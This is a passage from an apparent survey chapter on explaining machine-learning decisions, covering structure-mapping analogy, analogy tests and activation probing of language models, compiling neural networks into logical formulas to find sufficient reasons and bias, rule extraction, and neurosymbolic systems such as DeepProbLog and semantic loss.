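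People don't carry over every relation either. The sun is more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass belongs to the analogy. Gentner explains this by the principle of systematicity, a preference for relations that form a connected system. Mass is connected to the other relations in a way that heat is not, because if the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. Statements about other statements, which Gentner calls higher-order relations, connect the parts of such a system. An example is "the attraction causes the revolving".

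Matching relations differs from the overall similarity that case-based systems rely on. The number 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, but "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4". When both attributes and relations match, as they do between two solar systems, Gentner calls it literal similarity.

### From flowing water to flowing heat

Gentner's rules depend only on the form of the descriptions, so a program can follow them. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989) describe one in *The Structure-Mapping Engine* and run it on a short example. In the base, water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is greater. In the target, heat flows along a metal bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. The target description includes the temperature difference but omits what causes the flow. The descriptions also include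 the distracting facts that the beaker is wider than the vial and that water and coffee are both liquids with a flat top.

The engine works in four steps:

1. It pairs statements that use the same relation, such as "flow" with "flow", and then the things in corresponding places, such as the beaker with the coffee. Quantities with different names, such as pressure and temperature, may also match.
2. It combines these pairs into the largest sets that are consistent. No object may have two partners, and if two statements match, their parts must match too.
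3. It looks for base statements that connect to the matched ones but have no counterpart in the target, and copies them over with the target's objects filled in.
4. It scores each set by adding up the evidence for its pairs. Each matched statement passes 80 per cent of its support down to its parts, so pairs under a deep structure score higher.

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* lists three resulting interpretations:

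| Matches | Score | Inference about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure with temperature, beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, water with heat, pipe with bar | 5.99 | The temperature difference causes the heat to flow |
| Diameter with temperature, beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube | 3.94 | None |
| Water with coffee, as flat-topped liquids | 2.44 | None |

The researchers used the engine's rules for literal similarity here. Its rules for analogy would ignore the flat tops and leave out the third interpretation.

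The matches and scores faithfully explain why the engine ranks the first interpretation highest, because it calculates the ranking from them. They do not show that the inference is true. Falkenhainer and colleagues call the inference a surmise, which something other than the engine must test. Somebody must also have chosen water as the comparison. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports that early experiments found memory tends to bring up cases with similar surface features, which would mean that people often choose comparisons badly. Other researchers later disputed this finding.

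The engine also depends on how the researchers worded the descriptions. They used the word "flow" for both water and heat. Had they written "pour" for one and "conduct" for the other, the engine would not have matched them. Gentner deliberately requires identical relations, because if similar ones were enough, the theory would have to explain what makes relations similar, then what makes their components similar, and so on. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, describe how people get around mismatches in wording by redescribing a situation, for example by turning "the planet is smaller than the sun" into "the sun is larger than the planet". Much of the work of finding an analogy may therefore go into describing the situations, before any mapping begins.

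### A is to B as C is to D

A simpler form of analogy needs only a table of features. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, proposes explaining decisions with analogical proportions, in which a is to b as c is to d. For yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0, a proportion holds if a − b = c − d. Six of the sixteen possible combinations pass this test. For features scaled from 0 to 1, one version measures how nearly the proportion holds:

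v(a, b, c, d) = 1 − |(a − b) − (c − d)|

If the two differences do not have the same sign, v is 0. The method averages v over all features. To classify a new case d, it searches the training data for trios a, b and c that form strong proportions with d. It assumes that the decisions follow the same proportion and takes a vote across the trios.

The lender from the first section shows why a vote is needed:

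| Applicant | Steady income | Clean record | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | no | approve |
| b | yes | no | no | refuse |
| c | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| d | yes | no | yes | ? |

Applicant b differs from a only in lacking a clean record, and d differs from c in the same way. The proportion is perfect and implies that the lender refuses d, but the lender approves d, who has a guarantor. The other seven possible applicants supply six perfect trios for d, counting trios that differ only by swapping b and c as one. Four imply approval, one implies refusal, and one gives no answer because its decisions do not fit any proportion. The majority vote correctly implies approval, but someone who wanted to justify a refusal could cite the one trio that supports it.

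Hüllermeier's own example uses 172 mathematics journals that experts had sorted into four quality classes. Each journal has five scores, such as citations per year. The manager of a class B journal may not be convinced by a comparison with a similar journal in the same class, since the manager's journal might be just enough better to deserve an A. An analogy can address the difference directly, for example by using two other journals that differ by the same 100 articles a year, one rated A and the other B.

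Preferences suit this method even better, because a preference is already a relation between two things. To explain why a model ranks journal c above journal d, one finds a known pair, a ranked above b, whose scores differ in much the same way. Neither a nor b has to resemble c or d.

Hüllermeier counts it as an advantage that analogies are plentiful, since the number of trios grows with the cube of the number of examples. For each of the 172 journals, there are nearly five million ordered trios to choose from. But with so many, it may also be easy to find an analogy for a wrong classification. If a model decides by the vote, the trios that voted faithfully explain its decision. Hüllermeier also suggests using analogies as a surrogate for other models, in which case they need only agree with the model's result. The proposal has had little testing, and Hüllermeier describes the evidence for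 it as anecdotal. Its relations are only differences between feature values, so they cannot express that one event caused another or who sued whom.

### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

Language models start from text, so they have to find the relations themselves. Researchers often test this with strings of letters. If abc becomes abd, what does lmn become? Most people answer lmo, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Petersen and colleagues point out that lmd is also valid, if the rule is to replace the last letter with d.

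Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, recount a dispute about such problems. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as people or better, and concluded that it had an emergent, humanlike capacity for analogy. But GPT-3 had seen the alphabet many times in training, and in 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell changed the order of the letters. The accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply, while people did about as well as before. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2025 that models do better on altered alphabets if they can run code for auxiliary steps such as counting.

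If the reply is right, the earlier models may have identified the relation but failed to keep track of letter positions in the unfamiliar alphabet. Critics could answer that the people in Lewis and Mitchell's study could do both, and that a rule barely counts as an analogy if one can't apply it to new material.

Long and colleagues then tested five newer models on the altered alphabet from the 2025 reply. Suppose the new order begins m, q, a, t, z. If mqa becomes mqt, then qat becomes qaz. Other problems ask the model to extend a string, step its first letter back, remove a repeated letter, repair a wrong one or sort the letters. Half the problems use neighbouring letters (interval 1) and half use letters two places apart (interval 2). Each model configuration answered 1,200 problems:

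| Model | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People scored 51.5 per cent at interval 2 in the 2025 study. Familiarity with the usual alphabet can't explain GPT-5.4's scores, so Lewis and Mitchell's finding no longer holds for the best model in this test. Results varied among the other models. At interval 2, Kimi-K3 repaired 48 per cent of the faulty strings and Qwen3.8-27B only 3 per cent. The effort setting also affected scores, with GPT-5.4 scoring 89.33 per cent at interval 1 on low.

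All 1,200 problems use the same scrambled alphabet and one of six known rules, so they test a narrow skill. The results show only that GPT-5.4's answers fit the intended rules, and Long and colleagues say that we cannot identify the process behind an answer from accuracy. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) accepts that language models behave as though they carried relations from one domain to another, but argues that they build no explicit mapping between the domains. A model might still represent the shared relation in its activations.

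### Looking for the relation inside the model

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, looked for a match between relations in three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. A typical prompt was "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the correct answer is George Orwell. They kept only analogies for which the model gave both facts correctly when asked directly but did not give the right answer without the first pair. A wrong answer was therefore unlikely to result from missing facts about the books.

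Researchers copied an activation into another prompt that led the model to describe in words what the activation contained. Facts about the individual names appeared in these descriptions whether or not the model solved the analogy. The relation "author of" appeared much less often when the model failed.

The researchers also blocked the last position in the prompt from using information from earlier positions. Blocking access to "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers reduced accuracy, while blocking access to "Persuasion" made little difference. The position of "Jane Austen" apparently already held the information needed from the first pair.

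Lee and colleagues then tried to repair failed analogies. Replacing the first pair with one that had worked for the same relation corrected 32 to 38 per cent of them, depending on the model. For the rest, they copied activations from the second name to the word "as", which corrected another 26 to 38 per cent. Some failures therefore seem to occur when the model has already extracted the relation and has to apply it to the new name.

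This is fairly good evidence that the models use a representation of the relation, but it doesn't show that they carry out a rule of the form "find the relation, then apply it". The copied activations held facts about the second name as well as the relation, and the repair rates come from whichever combination of layers worked best. A more direct test would swap "author of" for "publisher of" inside the model and check whether the answer changes from Orwell to Orwell's publisher.

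With stories, Lee and colleagues compared the activations for individual words, pairing words from two stories when each was the other's closest match. When a model correctly picked the analogous story, that story had more words paired with the original than a misleading story with similar vocabulary did. In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs". These pairs look like structure mapping, but the measure compares only words and does not check whether water is related to the house as air is to the lungs.

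Probing a model's activations can also overstate what the model knows. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 models to rank passages by how closely they paralleled a given one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the models scored at most 0.18 at finding rhetorical parallels in Augustine's sermons. A probe trained on their activations scored 0.93, which suggests that the activations contained information the models didn't use when prompted. But the probe may have picked up position more than rhetoric, because parallel lines in a sermon tend to be close together, and a ranking by distance alone scored 0.98. The prompts didn't offer this cue, since they listed the passages in random order. For stories with the same moral, where distance could not help, the probe and the prompted models both scored about 0.35. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus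 4.5 scored about 0.82 on the stories when prompted, but the researchers could not probe these closed models.

### A language model that describes and a program that maps

In a hybrid system, a language model turns text into a structured description and a separate program does the mapping. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called YARN, which picks the story most analogous to a given one. The language model splits each story into events, such as "Johnny had too many projects", and gives each event general labels, such as "workload" and "struggle". The mapping program scores how close the labels are in meaning, pairs the events one to one, starting with the best matches, and chooses the story with the highest total score.

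The researchers tested it on short stories with four options and on longer ones with two. "Near" analogies share surface details with the original story and "far" ones do not. With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the results were:

| Method | Short stories | Longer, near | Longer, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Language model alone, answering at once | 37% | 52% | 52% |
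| Language model alone, reasoning first | 41% | 79% | 42% |
| Mapping of unlabelled events | 17% | 67% | 24% |
| Mapping of events by general meaning | 41% | 67% | 46% |
| The same, with labels such as "struggle" | 46% | 63% | 47% |

The mapper's success depended mostly on the labels. Without them, it chose stories with similar wording and scored below chance on two of the three tests. With them, it beat the language model on the short stories but still scored below chance on far analogies. YARN first beat chance on every type of longer story when the language model reduced each story to a single phrase. That left nothing to map, so the program only compared two phrases.

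The comparison also somewhat overstates the hybrid's advantage, because the language model working alone received the extracted events and had to match them. When the researchers instead gave it the stories' sentences and asked about their messages, it got 88 per cent of the near analogies right without reasoning first, but only 47 per cent of the far ones. Both language models they tried had 8 billion weights, and a stronger one might not benefit from a mapper.

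YARN also maps less structure than Gentner's theory requires. It takes two events from each story, scores how similar the first events are and how similar the second events are, and averages the two scores. The formula doesn't compare how the two events in each story are related, for example whether one caused the other. Khojasteh and colleagues expect the labels to carry that information. An earlier hybrid, FAME, is closer to the original idea because a language model extracts relations between entities and the program matches those relations.

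In a preliminary experiment, the researchers instead converted each story into a graph of who did what to whom. This raised accuracy on the short stories to about 60 per cent, but they suspect that the method mainly detected similar grammar. In one item, a judge sentences someone for a crime, and that person faces the consequences. In the correct answer, a doctor diagnoses a disease and a treatment plan starts, described with nearly the same grammatical structure.

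YARN's list of matched events faithfully explains why the mapper scored one story higher, since the total score comes from those matches. It can also expose mistakes, such as a high score for matching "reward for hard work" with "rejection after hard work". But the list depends on the language model's descriptions, which can be wrong. In one story, the language model described a neighbour who had just graduated as a worker. In another, it labelled "Lily told a joke" as "message speech", although the point of the joke was to get through a difficult moment. A user who notices such an error can correct the label and run the mapping again, as a radiologist can overwrite a concept in the x-ray model. To find out why the language model produced that label, someone would have to examine the language model itself.

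## Reading a trained classifier as a logical formula

If every input to a classifier is yes or no, and its output is too, the classifier is a Boolean function: it gives one answer for every combination of inputs. We can write any such function as a formula with "and", "or" and "not". The lending classifier calculates a weighted sum of I (income), R (clean record) and G (guarantor), but its decisions are exactly those of the formula

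(I and R) or G

Eight combinations fit in a table, but a classifier with 256 inputs has about 10⁷⁷, too many to try one by one. Adnan Darwiche and several colleagues instead derive the formula from the classifier's weights.

### From neurons to a circuit

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, do this for networks whose neurons output 1 if their weighted sum is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. Each neuron is then a Boolean function too. Their example neuron outputs 1 when

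1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

Either A or B is enough when C is 0, but both are necessary when C is 1. The neuron's formula is therefore "(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)", and slightly different weights would give the same formula.

The method has three steps:

1. Convert each neuron into a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates.
2. Connect these circuits in the same way as the network connects its neurons.
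3. Rewrite the whole circuit in a form that makes questions about it easy to answer.

The third step, called knowledge compilation, is needed because it can be hard to tell whether an arbitrary circuit ever outputs "yes". Two parts joined by "and" may each be possible on their own but require opposite values of the same input. In the compiled circuit, parts joined by "and" never share an input, so a program can check them separately. Alternatives joined by "or" are never true together, which makes it easy to count cases. The lending formula becomes

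G or (not G and I and R)

Four of the eight possible applicants have a guarantor, and the classifier approves them all. It also approves one of the other four, so we can count five approvals without going through the table.

### Reasons for two approvals

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use such circuits to define the reasons for a decision. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of the case's features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. The complete reason is all the sufficient reasons joined by "or". A feature is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason. If there is only one sufficient reason, it is also the necessary reason.

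Suppose two approved applicants both have an income and a clean record, but only the second has a guarantor. To find the complete reason for each approval, Darwiche and Hirth's method changes the compiled circuit in two ways. Wherever the circuit branches on a feature, the method adds an option for cases in which both branches lead to the same decision, so that the feature doesn't matter. The lending circuit branches on the guarantor, and both branches lead to approval if I and R hold:

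G or (not G and I and R) or (I and R)

The method then deletes every option that conflicts with the applicant's features. The first applicant has no guarantor, so the method deletes "G", and the rest simplifies to "I and R". For the second applicant, it deletes the middle option, which leaves "G or (I and R)". Without the added option, the second approval would seem to depend on the guarantor alone.

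| | Income and clean record, no guarantor | Income, clean record and guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons | income and record | income and record; guarantor |
| Complete reason | income and record | (income and record) or guarantor |
| Necessary features | income, record | none |
| Smallest losses that reverse the decision | income; record | income and guarantor; record and guarantor |

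Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with a single sufficient reason. The lender can tell the first applicant, "We approved you because you have a steady income and a clean record." The lender can't give the second applicant an explanation of this form, since that approval has more than one sufficient reason. But the lender can say that the approval would stand even without the guarantor, because of the income and the record. It would also stand without the clean record, because of the guarantor.

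The last row of the table matches a later, different use of the term "necessary reason". In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) use it for a minimal set of features such that changing all of them can reverse the decision. The second approval has two necessary reasons in this sense and none in the 2020 sense.

The definitions also apply to refusals. For the applicant who has only an income, the one sufficient reason for refusal is having neither a clean record nor a guarantor. That reason doesn't include the income, which LIME gave a positive weight.

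### Finding a protected feature

Suppose a regulator forbids lenders from considering guarantors, because people from poor families seldom have one. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features would change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. The second applicant's approval is unbiased by this test, because the income and record are a sufficient reason without the guarantor.

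That approval still shows that the classifier is biased. By another of their theorems, if a protected feature appears in any sufficient reason for any decision, the classifier must make a biased decision about somebody. Here, one biased decision is about an applicant with only an income, whose loan depends on having a guarantor.

Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a university admissions classifier in which coming from a rich hometown is a protected feature. Robin and Scott both come from rich hometowns, passed the entrance exam, and have good grades and work experience. The only difference is that Scott has applied before. The classifier admits both. Two of the five sufficient reasons for admitting Robin leave out the hometown, so the decision to admit Robin is unbiased. All four sufficient reasons for admitting Scott include it, and the classifier would have rejected him if his hometown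 had not been rich.

The test detects only the use of features on the protected list. If a classifier uses postcodes but not ethnicity, ethnicity will never appear in its reasons, however closely the two are correlated. The test will flag the use of postcodes only if someone has added them to the list.

### What compiled networks revealed

Shi and colleagues compiled small image networks that tell two handwritten digits apart into circuits. Each image had 16 by 16 black-or-white pixels, which gave 256 yes-or-no inputs. The networks had two layers of small filters and one output neuron. A network that distinguished 0 from 1 got 98.74 per cent of test images right, and its circuit had 5,900 nodes.

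For one image of a 0, the shortest sufficient reason was three white pixels. If those three are white, the network answers "0" whatever the other 253 pixels are. The researchers filled in the rest to look like a 1, and the network still answered "0". They conclude that the network had learned only which pixels best separate the training images, not the conceptual difference between the digits. A highlighted patch or a list of weights might have hinted at this problem, but the sufficient reason proves that the network answers "0" for every image with those three white pixels.

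The researchers also compared two networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 2, which had the same design but started training from different random weights. An image's robustness is the smallest number of pixels one must change to reverse the network's answer. To average robustness over all possible images, the method first finds the images whose answer stays the same when any single pixel is changed. It then finds the images that stay in that group when any single pixel is changed, and repeats this step, counting the images at each stage.

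| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average robustness, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |

The accuracies are close, but the first network is much harder to fool. The difference in robustness is smaller on the test images than on all possible images, nearly all of which look like random noise. The test images matter more to anyone who plans to use the networks on real digits.

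### How far exact methods reach

Once the circuit is in a suitable form, finding an image's robustness takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The hard step is compiling the circuit, which is NP-hard even for one neuron, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Rounding the weights helps because a circuit that reads the inputs one by one then has fewer different running totals to track. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons with 256 inputs to distinguish 0 from 1. With weights rounded to two digits, accuracy was still 98.6 per cent, but with five digits all ten attempts to compile a neuron ran out of memory.

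These experiments date from 2020, and their networks are tiny by today's standards. A large language model has billions of weights, and its activations take many values instead of two.

Some questions remain hard even with the circuit. Darwiche and Hirth can compute the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size, but it may represent exponentially many sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Ji cite a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists, even for a decision tree. Their own algorithm is much more efficient at finding the smallest sets of changes that can reverse a decision. It may therefore be easier to tell an applicant what to change than to give the shortest justification for the refusal.

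*On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (De Colnet and Marquis, 2023) gives an efficient way to list, one after another, all the reasons a compiled circuit can output "yes", where a reason is a minimal condition under which it does so. Listing only the reasons that apply to one given case seems harder, because a program that lists them all and discards the rest may spend almost all its time on reasons it discards. An efficient method for the single-case task would also settle a long-standing open question in another area of computer science.

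An automated solver can answer each question without compilation. To find a sufficient reason, a program can start with all of an applicant's features and drop them one at a time. After each removal, the solver checks whether any applicant with the remaining features would get a different decision. If so, the program puts the feature back. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that such problems are hardly ever intractable in practice, even if they may be in theory. Modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and for random forests they found exact explanations faster than approximate methods did. This is a good reply to purely theoretical objections to exact explanations, but success with random forests does not show that solvers can handle large neural networks. Shi and colleagues agree that solvers can handle larger models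 than compilation can. Compilation, however, supports questions that require counting, such as how robust a network is on average.

### Rules that approximate the network

An older approach uses simpler rules that mostly agree with the network. In 1995, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained network. Each test in the tree checks whether at least m of n conditions hold. For the lender, such a tree might test whether an applicant has at least two of the three advantages. This rule agrees with the classifier on seven of the eight possible kinds of applicant. The exception is an applicant with only a guarantor, whom the rule refuses and the classifier approves. If such applicants are rare, the rule will seem almost perfect when tested on the lender's records.

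*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that lets users query a decision tree, which may be the model itself or an imitation of another model. The tool turns each path through the tree into a set of inequalities. Users can add what they know, for example that an applicant's age cannot fall, and ask for the smallest change that would alter the decision. They can also compare models. State and colleagues trained two trees on separate halves of a set of census records and asked what would change the prediction that one person had a low income. In one tree a capital gain above 5,095.5 was enough, while the other required more than 5,119. Advice based on the first tree could therefore fail after the model was retrained.

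When the tree imitates another model, the answers are only as reliable as the tree's fidelity, the share of cases in which the two agree. With at most three questions per path, fidelity ranged from 76.7 per cent on German credit records to 98.3 per cent on another set of credit data. Deeper trees imitate the model more closely but give longer rules. On the census records, two more levels of questions raised fidelity from 92.1 to 94.8 per cent.

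REASONX gives no explanation if the tree's prediction for the case differs from the model's or if the tree's confidence is too low. State and colleagues compared it with Anchors, a method that searches for a new rule for each case. At the strictest setting, REASONX's rules had a precision of about 98 per cent, against 93 for Anchors. But REASONX explained only 70 to 76 per cent of cases, while Anchors explained all of them, so part of REASONX's lead may come from skipping the harder cases.

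### A few interactions per input

Quanshi Zhang's research group claims that an ordinary network's output for a given input is the sum of a few interactions between the input's parts (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*). In "sit down and take it easy", for example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" together contribute the meaning "calm down", and this contribution disappears if any of the three is missing.

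To measure these contributions, the researchers mask parts of the input by replacing them with neutral values, and record the output v for every combination of masked and unmasked parts. The effect of a set S of parts is

w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where the sum covers every subset T of S, v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are unmasked, and the bars count parts. In words, w(S) is what the parts in S contribute together beyond the effects of all smaller sets.

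Take the lending applicant with all three advantages and let masking turn "yes" into "no". We can let v be the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, or the score that the classifier compares with zero:

| Unmasked parts | Effect on the decision | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1.5 |
| Income | 0 | 1 |
| Record | 0 | 1 |
| Guarantor | 1 | 2 |
| Income and record | 1 | 0 |
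| Income and guarantor, or record and guarantor | 0 | 0 |
| All three | −1 | 0 |

Each column adds up to the right output, here 1 for the decision and 2.5 for the score. In the decision column, income and record interact, and the −1 keeps the applicant's two sufficient reasons from being counted twice. The score column has no interactions. Whether this classifier contains an interaction therefore depends on which output we measure.

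Ren and colleagues prove that the effects reproduce the network's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input with n parts. The proof works for any function, including an untrained network, because it uses 2ⁿ effects to reproduce 2ⁿ outputs. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the effects encode the network's logic, although Ren and colleagues claim it does. Their comparison with other explanation methods has the same weakness, because it scores each method by how well it reproduces the masked outputs, which their effects do by definition.

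The finding that most effects are close to zero is more informative, because it doesn't follow from the proof. In networks for text, images and tables, 10 to 100 patterns were usually enough to approximate the output. The researchers also trained networks on functions whose patterns they knew in advance, and the strongest effects matched those patterns with scores of 0.97 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. So if a network's output depends on a few combinations, the method can find them.

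But some of the simplicity comes from the method. The number of strong effects depends on the neutral values used for masking, and the researchers adjust these values within narrow limits to reduce that number. Each input also has its own list of patterns, so the list for one sentence is not a rule for the next. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer, because an input with 20 parts already has over a million masked versions. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their method is far from efficient.

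### One formula for many programs

An exact formula shows which rule a classifier's decisions fit, but not how the classifier reaches them. The lender's lookup program, the stepwise program and the program with the regrouped rule work differently, but all three have the formula "(I and R) or G". So for any given applicant, the three programs' decisions have the same sufficient, complete and necessary reasons.

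A sufficient reason can include facts the program never checked. Suppose an expert system checks for a guarantor first and stops if it finds one. It approves the applicant with all three advantages without checking the income or the record, yet "income and record" is still a sufficient reason for the approval.

A sufficient reason can also omit a step that the program took. If a decision tree checks for a guarantor first, the path for an applicant without one is "no guarantor, income, clean record, approve". The sufficient reason drops "no guarantor", because a guarantor would not have changed the decision. Marques-Silva regards such extra conditions as redundant and concludes that even decision trees need formal explanations. This is right for an applicant who wants to know which facts were enough to determine the decision, but someone who wants to know how the tree reached it needs the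 whole path, including the redundant steps.

Shi and colleagues describe logical approaches as "independent of any of the models parameters". This lets an auditor prove that a decision did not depend on a protected feature without understanding the network. But the independence comes from discarding the internal states that engineers would have to swap to find out how the network decides. The circuit from the second step of compilation still has a wire for each neuron's output, so engineers could run such swaps on it. The third step removes those wires and keeps only the relation between the inputs and the final answer.

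## Joining learned models to rules, solvers and proof checkers

Designers can write the rule first and build a system that uses it, instead of extracting a formula from a trained classifier. Such a system, called a neurosymbolic model, joins a neural network to explicit symbols and rules. The network usually handles the raw input, such as a photograph or a letter, and the rules handle the reasoning.

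Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a classification of these systems into six types, ordered by how closely the two parts are integrated. Ordinary neural networks are the first type, AlphaGo belongs to the second, and the classification's author knew of no system of the sixth. Other researchers sort the systems differently. For judging explanations, it helps most to ask where the system makes its decision:

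1. The network makes predictions, and rules calculate the decision from them.
2. The network decides alone, but rules influenced its training.
3. A model proposes an answer, and an outside program completes, accepts or rejects it.

### Learning to read digits from their sums

The best-known system of the first kind is DeepProbLog, a programming language in which neural networks supply the probabilities of facts and logical rules combine them. In *DeepProbLog* (2018), Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues used it to add handwritten digits. The program needs only two statements. The first uses a network to assign each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and the second defines the sum of two images as the sum of their digits. The training examples give the sum of each pair of images but not the individual digits.

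Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, ask how probable it is that two images add up to 1, given these predictions:

| | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of any other digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second image | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Only two pairs of digits add up to 1. The probability of 0 and 1 is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and the probability of 1 and 0 is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. The probability that the digits add up to 1 is therefore 0.50.

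If the correct sum is 1, the loss is −log 0.50, or about 0.69, and training lowers it by raising the 0.50 probability of that sum. A small increase in the probability that the first image is a 0 raises that probability by 0.6 times as much, because the second image is a 1 with probability 0.6. The same increase in the probability that the first image is a 1 raises it by 0.2 times as much. The program passes these figures back to the network, and ordinary training adjusts the weights.

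The reading "0 and 1" accounts for 0.48 of the 0.50, or 96 per cent. With the usual kind of output layer, the training step is the same as if somebody had labelled the first image "96 per cent a 0, 4 per cent a 1" and the second image the other way round. The step therefore pushes the first image's probability of being a 1 down from 0.1 towards 0.04, even though the reading "1 and 0" also gives the correct sum.

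At the start of training, the network might give every digit a probability of 0.1. A sum of 1 then shows only that each image is a 0 or a 1. But a sum of 0 can come only from two 0s, and a sum of 18 only from two 9s. Once the network recognises some digits, it can learn others from sums that pair them with digits it already recognises. In tests of a similar system, *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) reports that a network trained only on sums read about 97 per cent of digits correctly.

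Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that had to choose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate. After training on single digits, it could also add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program.

DeepProbLog consults a rule, in the sense used for the lender's programs, because it decides by reading a rule that somebody wrote into it. "The sum is probably 1 because the images are probably a 0 and a 1" is a faithful explanation of that step. A user who sees that the network has misread a digit can correct the digit, and the rule will give the new sum.

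### Rules that disappear after training

In the second arrangement, designers turn the rule into a penalty. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define one that depends on how probable it is that the network's outputs satisfy the rule:

semantic loss = −log Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pᵢ)

The sum covers every combination of "yes" and "no" outputs that satisfies the rule. For each combination, the first product multiplies the probabilities of the "yes" outputs, and the second multiplies those of the "no" outputs. During training, the designers add a multiple of this penalty to the usual loss.

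Suppose a lender's network estimates a probability of 0.9 that an applicant has a guarantor and 0.6 that the loan should be approved. The rule is that anyone with a guarantor gets the loan. Only refusing an applicant who has a guarantor breaks the rule, and this has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The outputs therefore satisfy the rule with probability 0.64, and the penalty is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the probability of approval or lowering the probability of a guarantor.

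The penalty applies only during training. If the network afterwards gives an application 0.9 for a guarantor and 0.3 for approval, the system refuses the loan and doesn't detect that this breaks the rule.

Penalties can still be very useful. Xu and colleagues trained a digit classifier with only 100 labelled images, plus the rule that every image shows exactly one digit. The rule also applies to unlabelled images, so the network could learn from those too, and its accuracy rose from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent. They also tested the penalty on two harder tasks, finding the shortest path through a small grid and predicting how people rank four kinds of sushi:

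| Task | Valid outputs, no penalty | Valid outputs, penalty | Fully correct, no penalty | Fully correct, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 7.0% | 69.9% | 5.6% | 28.5% |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7% | 55.3% | 1.0% | 13.6% |

These are large improvements, but three in ten of the proposed paths still did not connect the right points. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between encouraging a model to follow a rule and enforcing it.

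*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) enforces rules with an extra layer after the network. Before the system runs, a program works out how each choice limits the later ones. The layer then goes through the outputs in a fixed order and gives each one the most probable value that the rules and earlier choices allow. For example, if a rule requires all yellow shapes to be circles and "yellow" has already been chosen, the layer chooses "circle" even if the network gives "square" a higher probability.

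One task was to find the cheapest route across maps from the computer game Warcraft II. On maps of 12 by 12 squares, the researchers applied the layer at different stages:

| Where the rules apply | Valid routes | Cheapest routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 62.5% | 59.7% |
| In training only | 60.5% | 57.8% |
| At the decision only | 100% | 78.3% |
| In both | 100% | 78.7% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from applying the rules when the model made its decisions. Training with this layer and then removing it differs from training with a penalty, so this result does not show that penalties are useless.

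A valid output can still be wrong. On maps of 30 by 30 squares, every route was valid but only 12.1 per cent were optimal. The layer can also introduce errors, because it never revises an earlier choice. If the network labels a blue square as yellow, the layer will change the correct label "square" to "circle".

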